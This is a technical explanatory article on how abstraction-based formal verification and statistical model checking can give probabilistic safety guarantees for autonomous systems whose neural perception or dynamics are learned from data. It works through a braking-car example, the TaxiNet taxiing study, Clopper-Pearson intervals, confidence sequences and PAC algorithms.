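# Whether abstraction-based verification can give provable guarantees when components are learned from data

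## Conservative abstractions and where data enters them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a desired property, such as never entering a dangerous state. Most real systems have too many states for a direct proof, so engineers use abstraction-based verification: they build a simpler model, prove the property for that model, and infer that it holds for the original system. The simpler model is called the abstract model, or abstraction, and the original system is called the concrete system.

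Abstraction-based verification was developed for circuits and programs, whose design files or source code determine exactly what they can do. No such document specifies how often a car's camera and neural network will miss a parked van in the rain, so an engineer has to estimate that rate from test images. A proof that relies on the estimate holds for the real car only if the abstract model allows everything the concrete system can do. An abstraction that meets this condition is called conservative, or sound. It is also called an over-approximation, because it may allow behavior that the concrete system can't produce.

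### The braking car

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when a neural network detects it. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write this kind of system as four equations, one for each part:

- Sensor: y(t) = g(x(t), w(t)). The camera turns the state x(t), meaning distance and speed, into an image y(t). The term w(t) collects everything else that affects the image, such as noise and weather.
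- Perception: z(t) = h(y(t)). The network turns the image into 1 (obstacle detected) or 0 (nothing detected).
- Controller: u(t) = c(z(t)). The output of the network determines the braking command.
- Dynamics: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). The command and the current state determine the next state.

The next state determines the next image, so this is a closed loop. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) calls a proof about the network alone open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification concerns the path of the whole car.

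Cleaveland and colleagues give their car three braking levels and ask for a proof that it always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle. A simpler car is enough to show the method. It drives at 10 metres per second and takes one image every second, the first between 35 and 45 metres from the obstacle. If the network misses the obstacle, the car travels another 10 metres. If the network detects it, the car brakes hard, stops 5 metres further on and stays there. This car must also stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle at all times. This is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps.

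The abstraction divides the distance into bins 10 metres wide, each named after its midpoint. Each bin is one abstract state, and the model has two more states, "stopped" and "unsafe". The miss rates in the last column are invented.

| Bin | Distance to obstacle | Next state after a detection | Next state after a miss | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 35 to 45 m | stopped | 30 m bin | 0.5 |
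| 30 m | 25 to 35 m | stopped | 20 m bin | 0.2 |
| 20 m | 15 to 25 m | stopped | 10 m bin | 0.1 |
| 10 m | 5 to 15 m | stopped or unsafe | unsafe | 0.05 |

The bottom row has two possible results after a detection. A car that detects the obstacle from 12 metres stops safely at 7 metres, but one that detects it from 8 metres stops at 3 metres, which is unsafe. Both detection distances lie in the same bin, so the model must allow both results. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses the general rule that one abstract state leads to another whenever some concrete state in the first can step to some concrete state in the second.

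### Why a proof about the model covers the car

Model checking is an exhaustive computation on a finite model. It takes the model and a property, and returns either "yes" or a counterexample, that is, a run of the model that violates the property. For a "yes" to carry over to the concrete system, the two need a simulation relation between them. Grumberg, in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, defines this as a pairing of concrete with abstract states that meets three conditions:

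- Every starting state of the system has a partner among the starting states of the model.
- Partners agree on the labels that the property mentions (here, safe or unsafe).
- Whenever a concrete state can step to some successor, its partner can step to a partner of that successor.

Pairing each distance with its bin satisfies all three, so a safety proof for the model also covers the car. Suppose the car had an unsafe run x(0), x(1), ..., x(k), ending 5 metres or less from the obstacle. Replacing each state with its bin would give a run of the model that ends in "unsafe", because the first bin is a starting state of the model and the model has a transition for every step the car can take. If the model checker has searched all runs and found none that ends there, the car has no unsafe run either.

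A "no" from the abstract model may not hold for the real system. The model contains a run in which the car detects the obstacle in the 10 m bin and still ends up unsafe, but a car that started at 42 metres can never do this. Clarke and colleagues call such a counterexample spurious, and their procedure splits abstract states until it disappears. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, the procedure needed three rounds of splitting and found a real error. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, use "complete" only for abstractions that carry answers in both directions. Proving safety requires only soundness, but an abstraction that is only sound can raise false alarms.

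A missing transition is far more harmful than a superfluous one. Suppose the network never missed an obstacle at 15 to 25 metres in testing, so the engineer leaves out the step from the 20 m bin to the 10 m bin. Every path to a crash uses that step, so without it the model checker correctly reports that a crash is impossible in the model. The transfer argument fails when the real car takes a step that the model lacks, and the checker has not searched anything that follows that step.

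### Adding chance to the model

With all its transitions included, the plain model shows that four misses in a row cause a crash. This is true but not very useful unless we also know how probable such a run is.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a finite model with two kinds of uncertainty, chance and choice. It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over next states, which governs chance. The actions have no probabilities, and in verification the analyst assumes the worst possible choice among them. For the braking car, detection is a matter of chance, while the result of a late detection in the 10 m bin is a choice, since it depends on a position the model does not record. An interval MDP gives only a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability, and an imaginary adversary picks the worst distribution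 within those limits. In the version that Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) implement as a software tool in *DARSY*, the adversary may pick a new distribution at every visit to a state.

The adversary sets every miss rate to its upper limit, so the car reaches the 10 m bin with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. From there the model allows a crash whatever the network does, so the car stays safe with probability at least 0.99. For the car that started at 42 metres, the 0.01 bound on the crash probability is pessimistic by a factor of twenty, because a detection at 12 metres would still prevent the crash.

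The transfer argument has a probabilistic form. Let p(k, x) be the true probability that the car stays safe for k more steps from concrete state x, and let V(k, s) be the lowest such probability that the adversary can bring about from bin s. The claim is that p(k, x) ≥ V(k, s) whenever x lies in s. For k = 0 both numbers are 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, and an unsafe state keeps the value 0 ever after. For one more step from a safe state, let μ be the true distribution over next bins from x. Then

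p(k+1, x) ≥ Σ μ(s′) · V(k, s′) ≥ V(k+1, s),

where the sum runs over all next bins s′. The first inequality applies the claim for k steps to each possible next state. The second holds because V(k+1, s) is the minimum of that same sum over all distributions that the intervals allow, and μ is one of them.

The argument in those lines depends on two facts. The true distribution μ must lie inside the intervals for every x in the bin, and the probabilities for the next step must depend only on x, not on what happened earlier. Both facts can follow from the construction when an engineer derives the model from equations, but neither does when the numbers come from data.

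Cleaveland and colleagues split the model into a controller-plant model, which covers f and c and is derived from physics and program code, and a perception model, which covers g and h and is built from labelled images. They prove that if both models are conservative, the combined model is too.

### Two senses of "learned"

"Learned" has two meanings that require different kinds of knowledge, so the common description of the network as the unknown part of such a system is only partly right.

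A trained network with known weights is a fixed mathematical function. It may have millions of parameters, but it contains no mystery in principle, and software can prove statements about it. A typical verifier takes a set of possible inputs, pushes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and divides the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen such tools. One of the competition's test networks has 138 million parameters. Another is a cut-down object detector of the YOLO family, the same family that Cleaveland and colleagues use for braking, and the task is to prove that it still finds an object after any change to the image within a stated limit. The scoring gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong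 one, which reflects how little an unsound proof is worth. (A small gap remains even here: many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round.)

These image properties, however, establish only what the network does near a given image. Analysing the network's weights cannot show how often the camera will produce a similar image at 22 metres on a wet evening, because that depends on the world outside the network. The error rate depends on both the network's behaviour near each image and how often such images occur, so it can be known only from data.

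Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, also study emergency braking. They replace the camera with an image generator, itself a neural network trained on simulated images, so that the whole loop consists of known functions. They divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells and, for a grayscale generator from earlier work, proved 6,536 cells safe and showed that the other 3,464 each contain a failure. The computation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. However, that generator reproduces unseen test images poorly, with a structural similarity of 0.449 on a scale where 1 means identical. They also trained a better generator, which reaches 0.713 on grayscale images. The proof covers every cell but applies only to generated images, and they write that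 "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sort approaches into three groups. Some researchers model the sensor and verify the network, as Akinwande and colleagues do. Others write a perception contract, a stated bound on perception error from which safety follows. A third group, including Watson and colleagues, measures how often each output occurs in each state and puts the resulting table into the model. This last approach works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyze their internals, but the whole proof then depends on the table. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) starts from the same kind of table and replaces its entries with intervals, because a finite dataset cannot determine them exactly.

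Like perception, the dynamics and the environment can be learned from data. An engineer may estimate them this way when there are no equations for, say, tyres on gravel or the movements of pedestrians. The tool of Badings and colleagues builds its interval MDP from simulated transitions without using the system's equations, though it requires a limit on how fast the dynamics change from one state to the next. Samari and colleagues count a few hundred articles on verification without an explicit model. They say the central difficulty is that finite data cannot contain every behaviour of the system, which is also the central difficulty for perception.

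### Two probabilities, one inside the other

Once data enters, a guarantee contains two probabilities, and they are easy to confuse. Badings and colleagues state the form of the result precisely. In slightly simplified notation it is

P_data[ P_run(the run meets the requirement) ≥ λ ] ≥ 1 − β.

The inner probability concerns a single run. With λ = 0.99, at least 99 of every 100 approaches to an obstacle end safely, on average. The outer probability concerns the dataset. An unlucky sample may contain too few hard images, and the bound computed from it will then be false. The confidence level, 1 − β, is the probability of drawing a dataset that yields a true bound. With β = 0.001, if a thousand engineers each collected their own data and ran the same calculation, on average at most one would obtain a false bound.

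Badings and colleagues point out that no method based on a finite sample can avoid the outer probability, although the user can bring it very close to 1. Bad luck in the dataset produces a false bound that applies to every car relying on it, whereas bad luck on the road affects one car at a time.

### Four gaps between data and a conservative model

If the entries in the earlier table of miss rates are estimates from test images, the car's true behaviour can fall outside the model in four ways.

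The network missed 10 of 100 obstacles in the 20 m bin, an observed miss rate of 0.1. With only 100 samples, the true rate could plausibly be 0.15, which would raise the crash bound from 1% to 1.5%. Confidence intervals account for this uncertainty.

**Unseen outcomes.** The network missed none of the obstacles in that bin. Estimating the probability of a miss as zero removes that transition from the model and, with it, every path to a crash. In the interval MDPs of Cleaveland and colleagues, each transition has either the interval [0, 0] or a lower limit above zero, so somebody must decide which outcomes are possible before assigning their probabilities, and a count of zero does not settle whether a miss is possible.

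**Variation inside a bin.** The rate of 0.1 is an average over distances from 15 to 25 metres, and the network probably does worse at the far end. The car moves exactly one bin width per step, so if it enters one bin at the far edge, it enters every later bin at the far edge too. Suppose the miss rates at the far edges are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.16. The car then reaches the 10 m bin with probability 0.029, nearly three times the probability calculated from the average rates. More images would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce this error.

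**Dependence and change.** Multiplying 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 assumes that a miss at 40 metres is independent of a miss at 30. But if the network fails to recognise an overturned lorry at one distance, it may well miss it at the next. If every obstacle missed at 20 metres was also missed at 30 and 40, the probability of reaching the 10 m bin is 0.1 instead of 0.01, even though every entry in the table is correct. The environment can also change from the test conditions. Watson and colleagues report that a network for guiding taxiing aircraft estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. As the dataset grew, an interval computed from bright images alone would narrow around the bright-image rate and exclude the night-time rate by a wider margin.

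## Turning finite counts into probability intervals

Sampling error is the easiest of these gaps to close, because most of the mathematics has existed since the 1930s, but many perception models did not account for it. The simplest such model is a confusion matrix, a table that developers already compile to evaluate a network. It counts how often the network gave each output for each true state. Dividing each count by its row total gives a frequency, which a model checker will treat as an exact probability.

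### The TaxiNet study

In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built such a model for an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The team divided the distance into five bands and the heading into three. They then replaced the camera and the network with a random draw of the estimated band, using the frequencies observed when the network was run on 11,108 labelled images. The size of this abstraction depends only on the number of bands, not on the size of the network.

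These are the counts for the heading, with frequencies in brackets:

| True heading | Network output: straight | Network output: left | Network output: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The team used the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. Two bad estimates in a row are enough to cause the excessive turn. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 0.27 the controller steers right, mostly because the network classifies the straight heading as a left one. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. If the network then places it on the line (probability 0.339) with a left heading (probability 0.107), the controller steers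 right again and the turn exceeds 35 degrees. Adding up the probabilities of all such paths in the published model gives a failure probability of about 1% after two steering commands.

That figure is the product of 0.339 and 0.107, because the model treats errors in position and heading as independent. If the same bad images spoil both estimates, the two errors could occur together with probability 0.107, and the failure probability would be nearly three times as high. Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed independence to keep the model small, and they note that a joint table for position and heading would be more precise.

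They also added a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. From a separate set of 5,554 images, they extracted conditions on the values of individual neurons that were associated with large errors. One condition held for 755 images, and the network was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on all of them. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for the heading and from 62% to 66% for the position. In the two-command example, the failure probability drops from about 1% to 0.4%.

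The team conceded that their frequencies "can be off by an arbitrary amount from the true probabilities", so they used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, at levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the guard. Plain model checking took less than 0.1 seconds at a horizon of 30, but FACT could not get past a horizon of 4 in two hours, and even then the team had to leave out every transition with a count of zero. The published paper calls the abstraction "conservative" but also recommends reading the results as an "average-case" analysis, which is the more accurate description.

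The test set also has the fewest images from the two outermost bands, where errors matter most because one wrong command can take the aircraft off the taxiway. Those bands have 398 and 629 images, compared with 4,084 for the central band.

A table with one row per state has an advantage over a single accuracy figure when the controller changes. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* points out that a new controller changes how often the aircraft visits each state, which shifts the overall accuracy. The new controller doesn't change the probability of each output in a given state. Those probabilities can still depend on the weather and the light, so Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each environment condition.

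### An interval that never covers too little

Suppose the network in the braking car has a true miss rate of 1% in some bin, and an engineer tests it on 200 frames. She has a 13% chance of seeing no misses, and so entering a rate of zero in the model, and a 27% chance of seeing exactly one. The rate she enters will therefore be too low in 40% of cases. The model checker then returns a verdict that is too favourable, and nothing in the verdict shows that the rate was only an estimate. Cleaveland and colleagues are referring to this problem when they write that point estimates put the conservatism of the model at risk.

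Their remedy is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. To find its upper limit, take each candidate miss rate and compute the probability of seeing as few misses as the test produced, or fewer. Discard the candidate if that probability is below a chosen error level δ. The highest rate that survives is the upper limit U. For k misses in n frames, U solves

Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

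The lower limit comes from the same procedure, using the probability of at least as many misses as were observed. A two-sided interval splits the error probability equally between the two limits.

With no misses, the equation simplifies to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. For 200 frames and δ = 0.05, this gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. At 95% confidence, U is approximately 3/n. This limits what testing can establish, because bounding the miss rate at one in a million requires about three million frames without a miss.

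The limit falls below the true miss rate p with probability less than δ. This happens only if the observed count is so low that, at rate p, a count that low or lower has a probability below δ. Let k* be the highest count for which this is true. The limit is then false exactly when the test yields k* misses or fewer, which has a probability below δ by the choice of k*. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for 20 frames as well as for 20,000. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual error probability is usually somewhat smaller than δ. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) therefore calls the interval's common name, the "exact" method, slightly misleading.

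The usual textbook interval has no such protection. It treats the observed frequency p̂ as normally distributed and computes

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With zero misses, this gives the interval from 0 to 0, which implies that the network certainly never misses. In the example with a true rate of 1%, that happens in 13% of datasets, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate at most 87% of the time. The Wilson interval, a better normal approximation, avoids this zero-width interval, but its coverage reaches the nominal level only on average over possible miss rates. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* rejects it because its coverage can fall below that level near 0 and 1, where a good network's miss rates lie. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also chooses Clopper-Pearson because it does not depend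 on large-sample assumptions.

Hoeffding's inequality is also safe, and Meggendorfer and colleagues describe it as the standard choice in statistical model checking, which verifies systems from samples. But it applies to any bounded quantity and doesn't use the fact that each frame is either a hit or a miss. For 200 frames without a miss, it gives an upper limit of 8.7% on the probability of a miss, instead of 1.5%.

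### Many bins at once

A 95% limit for one bin does not give 95% confidence in the whole table. With 50 bins and up to a 5% chance of error in each, the engineer should expect up to 2.5 false limits on average, and she cannot tell which they are.

The standard fix is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so to have 95% confidence in all 50 bins together, the engineer allows each bin an error probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001. With no misses in 200 frames, the upper limit on each bin's miss probability becomes 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or about 3.4%. Lowering that limit back to 1.5% takes about 460 frames per bin without a miss.

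The bound holds however the errors in different bins depend on each other. If the errors are independent, each bin may have an error of 0.001025 instead of 0.001, but Meggendorfer and colleagues found that this refinement reduced the number of samples by only about 1% on average. When the network has many possible outputs, the sum must include every entry of the confusion matrix, and the bound becomes more pessimistic because all entries in a row come from the same images.

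The division into bins accounts for most of the data needed. With 50 bins of 200 frames each, the engineer uses 10,000 frames, and the upper limit on the error rate for a bin with no observed errors is 3.4%. Spreading the same frames over 10 bins gives each bin 1,000 frames and lowers that limit to 0.53%. However, wider bins average over states in which the network may perform very differently.

### From intervals to a guarantee

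The intervals go into an interval MDP, and the model checker finds the worst probabilities they allow. For the braking car, these are the upper limits on the miss probabilities, since a miss is always worse than a detection. Suppose the engineer tested 200 frames in each of the bins at 40, 30 and 20 metres and found 100, 40 and 20 misses. The frequencies are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which gave a crash bound of 1%. For 95% confidence in all three limits together, the one-sided upper limits are about 0.577, 0.268 and 0.155. Their product is 0.024, so the car stays safe with probability at least 97.6% instead of 99%. With 800 frames per bin and the same frequencies, the crash bound would fall to about 1.6%. The 10 m bin needs no limit, because the model already allows a crash from there whatever the network does.

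With three or more outputs the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the adversary can't raise all the bad ones at will. Take a state with these invented intervals:

| Output | Probability interval | Chance of staying safe afterwards | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Small error | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Large error | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

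The model checker first assigns each output its lower limit, and these limits add up to 0.86. It then assigns the remaining 0.14, starting with the most dangerous output. Large errors get 0.05, which brings them to their upper limit, and small errors get the other 0.09. The chance of staying safe is then 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.957. The checker repeats this for every state, working backwards from the last time step.

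The nested guarantee for a dataset D now follows from two premises. Write θ* for the table of true rates, I(D) for the set of tables that the intervals allow, and V(D) for the lowest safety probability that the model checker finds over that set. The first premise is statistical and the second comes from model checking:

- Statistics: P_data[ θ* ∈ I(D) ] ≥ 1 − α.
- Model checking: if θ* ∈ I(D), then P_run(safe) ≥ V(D).

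Together they give

P_data[ P_run(safe) ≥ V(D) ] ≥ 1 − α.

For the car, α is 0.05 and V(D) is 0.976. The 5% applies to the sampling of the dataset, not to the car's driving, so multiplying 0.95 by 0.976 does not give the probability that the car is safe.

Counting frames can support only the first premise, and only if the frames are independent draws from the conditions in which the car will drive. Consecutive frames of one video are not independent. The second premise is the transfer argument for interval MDPs, which can still fail if the miss rate varies within a bin or depends on earlier misses.

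### Getting more from the same samples

An engineer whose bound is too weak can collect more frames or use them more efficiently. Meggendorfer and colleagues studied the second option on standard benchmark models. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson intervals reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 1.28 on average. The larger savings came from identifying which probabilities affect the property and which, like the miss rate in the 10 m bin, do not. With all improvements together, their method matched the older one's precision on nine problems with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. In the most extreme case, it needed 455 samples where the older method needed 61,140.

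These methods take the dataset as given. In practice, people often collect some data, compute a bound, find it too weak and collect more.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the true miss rate is 1.5% and an engineer hopes to certify that it is below 1.5%. She computes the 95% upper limit after 200, 400 and 600 frames, and stops as soon as the limit is below 1.5%. This happens if she has seen no misses after 200 frames, at most one in total after 400, or at most three in total after 600. Each of these outcomes has a probability below 5%, but the probability that at least one of them occurs is 6.6%, and every further look increases it.

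Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, for the usual kinds of interval, including Clopper-Pearson, there are true rates and error levels at which rechecking the interval indefinitely as samples arrive will, with probability 1, produce one that excludes the true rate. The width of these intervals shrinks like 1/√t after t samples, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the running average repeatedly strays slightly further than that from the true rate. An engineer who is free to choose when to stop sampling can therefore stop when the interval is wrong.

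Kueffner and colleagues list six published methods that use their full error allowance each time they check the data, a common mistake that invalidates the correctness proofs. They could not find an implementation that failed reliably, because Hoeffding intervals are wide enough to hide the error. Switching those methods to tighter intervals without fixing the proofs would remove this accidental safety margin.

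The repair is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, ... that are all correct together:

P_data[ p ∈ Cₜ for every t ] ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary interval gives the weaker statement that P_data[ p ∈ Cₜ ] ≥ 1 − δ for each t fixed in advance. One way to get the stronger statement is to apply the union bound to looks as well as bins. The engineer might allow half of the total error at the first look, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third, and so on. This is sound, but it makes the intervals wider than necessary because it doesn't account for successive looks sharing most of their data.

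A better construction uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets on whether each new frame will be a miss, at odds that would be fair if the miss rate were q. He bases his bets on the frames seen so far. If q is the true rate, he can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability that he ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. If q is wrong, his money eventually grows. So the engineer discards every rate q against which the gambler has reached 20 euros, and the remaining rates form a 95% confidence sequence. She can check it after every frame and stop whenever she likes.

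This freedom makes the upper limit looser. For 200 frames without a miss, a simple version of the betting method, in which the gambler starts by treating all miss rates as equally plausible, gives an upper limit of 4.1%, compared with 1.5% for the one-time Clopper-Pearson method. The betting method needs about 630 frames without a miss to reach 1.5%. An engineer with a fixed set of images and one planned analysis should therefore use the Clopper-Pearson interval.

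For repeated sampling the comparison is reversed, because the alternative is an older sound method, not a one-time interval. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods by the number of samples each needed to reach a required precision. On average, their own best method needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method on each benchmark, and the earlier sound method needed 50 times as many. Their method directly bounds the average safety value of the next state, which the model checker needs, instead of bounding the individual probabilities. Clopper-Pearson intervals also did well, at 1.6 times, when the allowed error probability was divided among checks spaced further and further apart. Part of the gain over the older method comes from choosing better which states to sample next, which helps in a simulator but not with a fixed collection of photographs.

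Confidence sequences do not account for changes made to a network after its results are examined. In the TaxiNet study, the industrial partner began retraining the network after seeing the confusion matrices. A retrained network has new error rates, so the old counts no longer apply to it, and images that guided the retraining are no longer an independent test. The method of Kueffner and colleagues also requires as input a list of the transitions with nonzero probability.

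## Behaviour that never appears in the data

A finite sample cannot show that an unseen transition is impossible, so counting transitions cannot establish the support of the distribution, which is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. For example, a network that misses no obstacle in 200 frames may have a true miss rate of zero or of one in a billion. The difference hardly matters over a short drive, but over an unlimited one it can determine whether a crash is impossible or certain.

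### Two robots with the same test record

Suppose two warehouse robots drive in a circle. Robot A never crashes. Robot B crashes at each step with probability p = 0.000001, whatever happened before, and otherwise behaves exactly like robot A. An engineer who samples 10,000 steps of robot B will see no crash with probability (1 − p)^10,000, or about 99%, and her data will look just like data from robot A. Yet robot B will eventually crash with probability 1, because the probability of surviving t steps, (1 − p)^t, tends to zero as t grows.

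Collecting more data doesn't help, because p can always be smaller. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns an upper limit on the probability of ever crashing, and suppose the limit is correct with probability at least 95% for every system. Let q be the probability that the method returns a limit below 1 for robot A. Robot B produces the same data as robot A with probability (1 − p)^N, so the method returns a limit below 1 for robot B with probability at least q · (1 − p)^N. Any such limit is false, which means that

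q · (1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05.

This has to hold for every p above zero. As p shrinks, (1 − p)^N approaches 1, so q can be at most 0.05. A method that is sound for all systems must therefore give robot A, which never crashes, the useless limit of 1 at least 95% of the time.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for algorithms that learn a control strategy from samples. It concerns the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that, with a chosen confidence, the answer is within a chosen distance of the best possible one. The proof fixes the number of samples N, then makes a transition so rare that 2N + 1 steps miss it with probability at least 0.9. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) determines when a PAC guarantee is possible for linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language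 for properties such as "the car always stays safe" or "the car eventually arrives". It is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the property.

A time limit removes the jump in crash probability from 0 to 1. In 1,000 steps robot B crashes with probability at most 1,000 × p = 0.001, so a model without the crash transition underestimates the crash probability by at most 0.001. But the engineer doesn't know p. From 10,000 steps without a crash she can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.0003, which allows a crash probability of 26% over 1,000 steps. To certify a crash probability of at most 0.001 over 1,000 steps with the same confidence, she would need about three million steps without a crash.

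Many practical properties have a time limit. The braking car takes at most four images per approach, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* verifies properties that end after 100 or 200 steps.

### What would rule out an unseen transition

Without a time limit, the analyst has to supply knowledge that the samples lack. Kueffner and colleagues describe two common settings. In the grey-box setting, she knows which transitions have a probability above zero, but not how probable they are. In the black-box setting, she doesn't know which transitions are possible, but she knows a positive lower bound, p_min, on the probability of any possible transition. Some researchers have instead assumed that they know the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes until a system's starting state no longer affects where it is likely to be. Kueffner and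 colleagues object that the mixing time is as hard to compute as the answer.

Knowing p_min blocks the argument about the robots, because p can no longer shrink towards zero. Suppose p_min is 0.01 and a particular outcome has not occurred in n samples of one state and action. If the outcome were possible, the probability of missing it every time would be at most 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 0.001 when

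n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 687.3,

so after 688 samples the engineer can strike the outcome from the model with an error probability of 0.001. If p_min were one in a million, she would need 6.9 million samples.

The figure of 688 applies to one named outcome, such as a miss. If a state has 100 successors with a probability of 0.01 each, the chance that at least one has not appeared after 688 samples is about 9%. Dividing the allowed error probability of 0.001 among the 100 possible successors raises the requirement to 1,146 samples.

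*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a run keeps moving between two states. An unseen exit to the goal, however rare, would raise the probability of reaching the goal from 0.5 to 1. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give 99% confidence that no exit exists.

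Daca and colleagues consider p_min a mild assumption in many settings. For example, bounds on the rates of chemical reactions are typically known, and a model written in the PRISM language states its probabilities explicitly. The assumption is much harder to defend for a camera and a neural network. Setting p_min to 0.01 would mean that, in every distance bin, the network either never misses an obstacle or misses at least 1% of them. Nothing in physics or statistics rules out a miss rate between 0 and 1%, and the assumption becomes less plausible as training makes misses rarer. A network with a true miss rate of 0.1% has about a 50% chance of missing nothing in 688 frames, in which case the engineer would delete a transition that exists.

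Kueffner and colleagues cite an argument that a known set of transitions is the more realistic assumption for error rates. For perception, an engineer can supply such a set by declaring every output possible in every state. This is safe but makes the result less precise, and it doesn't help much over an unlimited run. If the model of robot A allows a crash probability of up to 0.0003 at every step, the adversary can choose that value each time, so the worst-case probability of ever crashing is 1. To prove that the probability is lower, the engineer needs a reason from outside the data why the dangerous transition cannot happen, such as a mechanical stop.

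### An algorithm for both settings

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, developed the first practical algorithm that gives PAC guarantees for MDPs without a time limit. It computes bounds on the probability of reaching a target, which can be the crash state. In the black-box setting it works as follows:

1. Simulate runs from the starting state, and count how often each action in each state leads to each successor.
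2. For every observed transition, compute a lower limit on its probability: the observed frequency minus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of samples of that state and action and δ is the error allowed for one transition.
3. These lower limits add up to less than 1. For the upper bound, treat the leftover probability as leading straight to the target. For the lower bound, treat it as never getting there.
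4. Look for sets of states that the runs do not leave. After at least ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min) samples of every action that stays inside such a set, treat the set as closed. If it doesn't contain the target, its probability of reaching the target is zero.
5. Recompute the bounds for all states. If they are still too far apart, simulate more runs and repeat the calculation with half the previous error allowance.

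In one of their examples, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. Out of five samples, one reaches the target and four reach the dead end. With δ = 0.1, the margin in step 2 is 0.48, so the lower limits are 0 for the target and 0.32 for the dead end. The upper bound on the probability of reaching the target therefore drops from 1 to 0.68. After 500 samples, the lower and upper bounds are roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An earlier algorithm needed more than a billion steps on this example before it could update anything.

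Step 4 depends on p_min, because a set of states that looks closed might have a very rare exit. In the grey-box version, the algorithm also receives the number of successors of each state-action pair. Once the samples include every successor, the algorithm can identify a closed set without statistics. It can also assign the leftover probability in step 3 to the worst known successor instead of to the target.

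Ashok and colleagues tested both versions on 16 problems, with 30 minutes for each. The grey-box version brought the bounds to within 0.01 of each other on 15 of them. The black-box version came within 0.1 on only six, and on five it learned nothing, leaving the bounds at 0 and 1. Four of the problems show the range:

| Problem | States | States explored, grey / black | Gap between bounds, grey box | Gap between bounds, black box |
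|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 670 | 29% / 27% | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| consensus | 272 | 100% / 100% | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 100% / 100% | 0 | 0.867 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 56% / 21% | 0 | 1 |

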